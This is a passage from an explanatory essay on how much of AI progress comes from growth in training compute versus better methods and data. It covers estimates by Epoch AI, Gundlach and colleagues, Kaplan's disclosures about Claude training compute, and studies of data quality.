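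Each factor of ten now contributes 1 to a total of 2, or half, in either order.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency has grown about sixfold a year. Multiplied together, these make effective compute grow almost 25-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 1.41 / 3.20, or 44 per cent, of that growth (ln 4.1 = 1.41 and ln 6 = 1.79), and better methods account for 56 per cent.

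### Where the sixfold figure comes from

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, needed a measure of ability that covered several years. Single tests are no use for this, because models go from failing almost every question to answering almost all of them within a year or two. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, assuming that

score = σ( α × (capability − difficulty) ).

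Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how steep it is for a particular test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting the capabilities and difficulties to all the scores together makes it possible to compare two models even if they have no test in common.

The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

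The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains several sizes of model trained in much the same way, so differences in capability within it should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

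e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very sensitive to k. The estimate is a fourfold gain a year using only the Llama 2 models, and a twentyfold gain using only the Llama 3.1 models. If extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress in methods.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the gain at about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but it assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on that estimate, acknowledges that the error could be large. It also describes how badly simple comparisons can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed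 similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow 244 million-fold in a year. The author's best guess is tenfold a year.

The table shows how the choice of estimate changes the split if compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 2 only | 4× | 50% |
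| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6× | 56% |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 62% |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 20× | 68% |

Most of these estimates put the two contributions within a factor of two of each other, as Grace's did in 2013. But they all assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and there is good evidence against that.

### Gains that grow with scale

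Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced its parts with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the switch to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the networks of the early 2010s. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped, much as Watson's scorers did.

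The missing progress seems to come mainly from the transformer. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and keep a summary of what came before. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. When Gundlach and colleagues set an easy target for the loss, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. With a harder target, which took more compute to reach, it needed only a twenty-ninth. When they extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, the total gain was 3,360-fold. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and text a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6.

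Two changes therefore produced 88 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as models grow. For someone still training with 10^16 operations, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, while ten years of improvement in chips gives a factor of 32.

The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the LSTM results to at least about 100,000 times the compute they had tested. A small error in the slope would change the totals considerably, and better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. The finding that transformers gain more from scale is better supported than the figure of 352.

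If it is right, the usual accounting can give methods credit for what developers achieved by spending more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Suppose A is 1,000. With a T of 10, capability is 100, and with a T of 100 it is 10,000. Compute has grown tenfold and capability a hundredfold. The standard method divides one by the other and reports that efficiency has grown tenfold, so half the progress goes to better methods, although nobody has changed A.

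The measured gain from better methods also depends on which model is used for comparison. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if companies kept training such models with ever more compute, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, but they would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

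This problem is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and another with three times as many the next. If the older methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. Had it tested the new methods with the previous year's compute, it might have found a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, so growth in compute inflates their figures only a little. If so, the doubt would apply to the long-run estimates.

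### What Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026 he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

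Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020. If training compute had then grown 4.1-fold a year, it would have reached 1.4 × 10^27 operations by 2026, at least 14 times what most of these Claude models used. Reaching 10^26 in those six years requires growth of only 2.6-fold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, better methods would then account for 65 per cent of progress, not 56. Their true share might be higher still, because overestimating the compute behind recent models means underestimating how efficiently their makers used it.

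Because the statement says "most", Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting it, as a commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out. Kaplan was also arguing about policy. He was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace their progress partly by limiting how far they reduce loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

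Kaplan objected that a model can improve a great deal after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from its successes. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

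The rise from 127 to 149 is good evidence that better text prediction is not the only way to improve models. It is less clear that the whole rise should be credited to better methods, because reinforcement learning also takes compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times more pretraining, but cost substantially more to run. Effective compute normally counts only training, so it leaves out the extra compute used to run these models.

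The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, measures of what the models could do did not speed up as much. An estimate of progress in methods therefore depends on whether researchers measure prediction or performance on tasks.

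### Methods that take compute to find

In the same article, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with methods having accounted for most recent progress, because companies need compute to find those methods.

IBM had already learned this with Watson, which took more than 5,500 experiments. The problem is worse with language models because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also do poorly in a small test but well in a large one, so a company with little compute may never discover its value.

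Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Using assumed rather than measured exponents, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 46 per cent, doubling their compute speeds it up by 37 per cent, and doubling both doubles the speed. If those exponents are even roughly right, much of the progress that the standard calculation attributes to methods depends on compute used outside the final training run.

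Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year. But the analysis suggests that a limit on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, so many useful ideas must still take little compute to find.

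Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts that growth in training compute will slow by about 2029, as investment and chip factories reach their limits. That slowdown may test how much progress in methods depends on compute. If the largest gains need ever larger models, progress in methods should slow too, perhaps after a delay.

### Which side does better data belong to?

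In the formula for effective compute, algorithmic efficiency covers everything except physical compute, including better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data account for most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Companies have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models, and they spend billions of dollars on this work.

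For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of seven yearly design recipes and seven public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest was far larger, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han report that better data cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

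If these gains were independent, using both would save a factor of 44. The newest design with the newest text saved a factor of only about 15, so the shares don't sum to the total even on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on design mattered little. Its main benefit, which a small experiment can't detect, may have been to make very large training runs possible, since without it they tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, because they have less room for useless material.

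Better data can come from a better method, such as a program that recognises useful pages; from more labour, such as paying experts to write worked answers; or from more compute. When a small model learns from the output of a large one, much of the saving comes from compute already used on the large one, as it did for the cheap ARC entries. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. This apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency doesn't count the compute used to train BERT.

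### Are these gains general principles?

The transformer is the kind of general method that Watson's critics wanted. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found it also gains more from scale than LSTMs do in modelling speech. It is hard to call the transformer brute force, even though most of its benefit appears only with a great deal of compute. A small experiment would have shown a useful improvement, but not how important the transformer would become.

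The smaller changes, such as better ways to adjust a network's parameters during training, are also general, because they help a language model with almost any subject. But each saves little compute, and together they look more like good engineering than a discovery about intelligence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes Chinchilla's new balance between model size and training data as the correction of a mistake. The mistake perhaps went unnoticed for so long because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge.

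Gains from data have the weakest claim to count as better methods. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a mix of web pages, medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older pages from Reddit. The ten tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so knowing about patents helped a model very little. Some of the twelvefold gain may therefore come from choosing text that resembles the test, which is closer to preparing Watson for rhyming clues than to finding a better way to learn.
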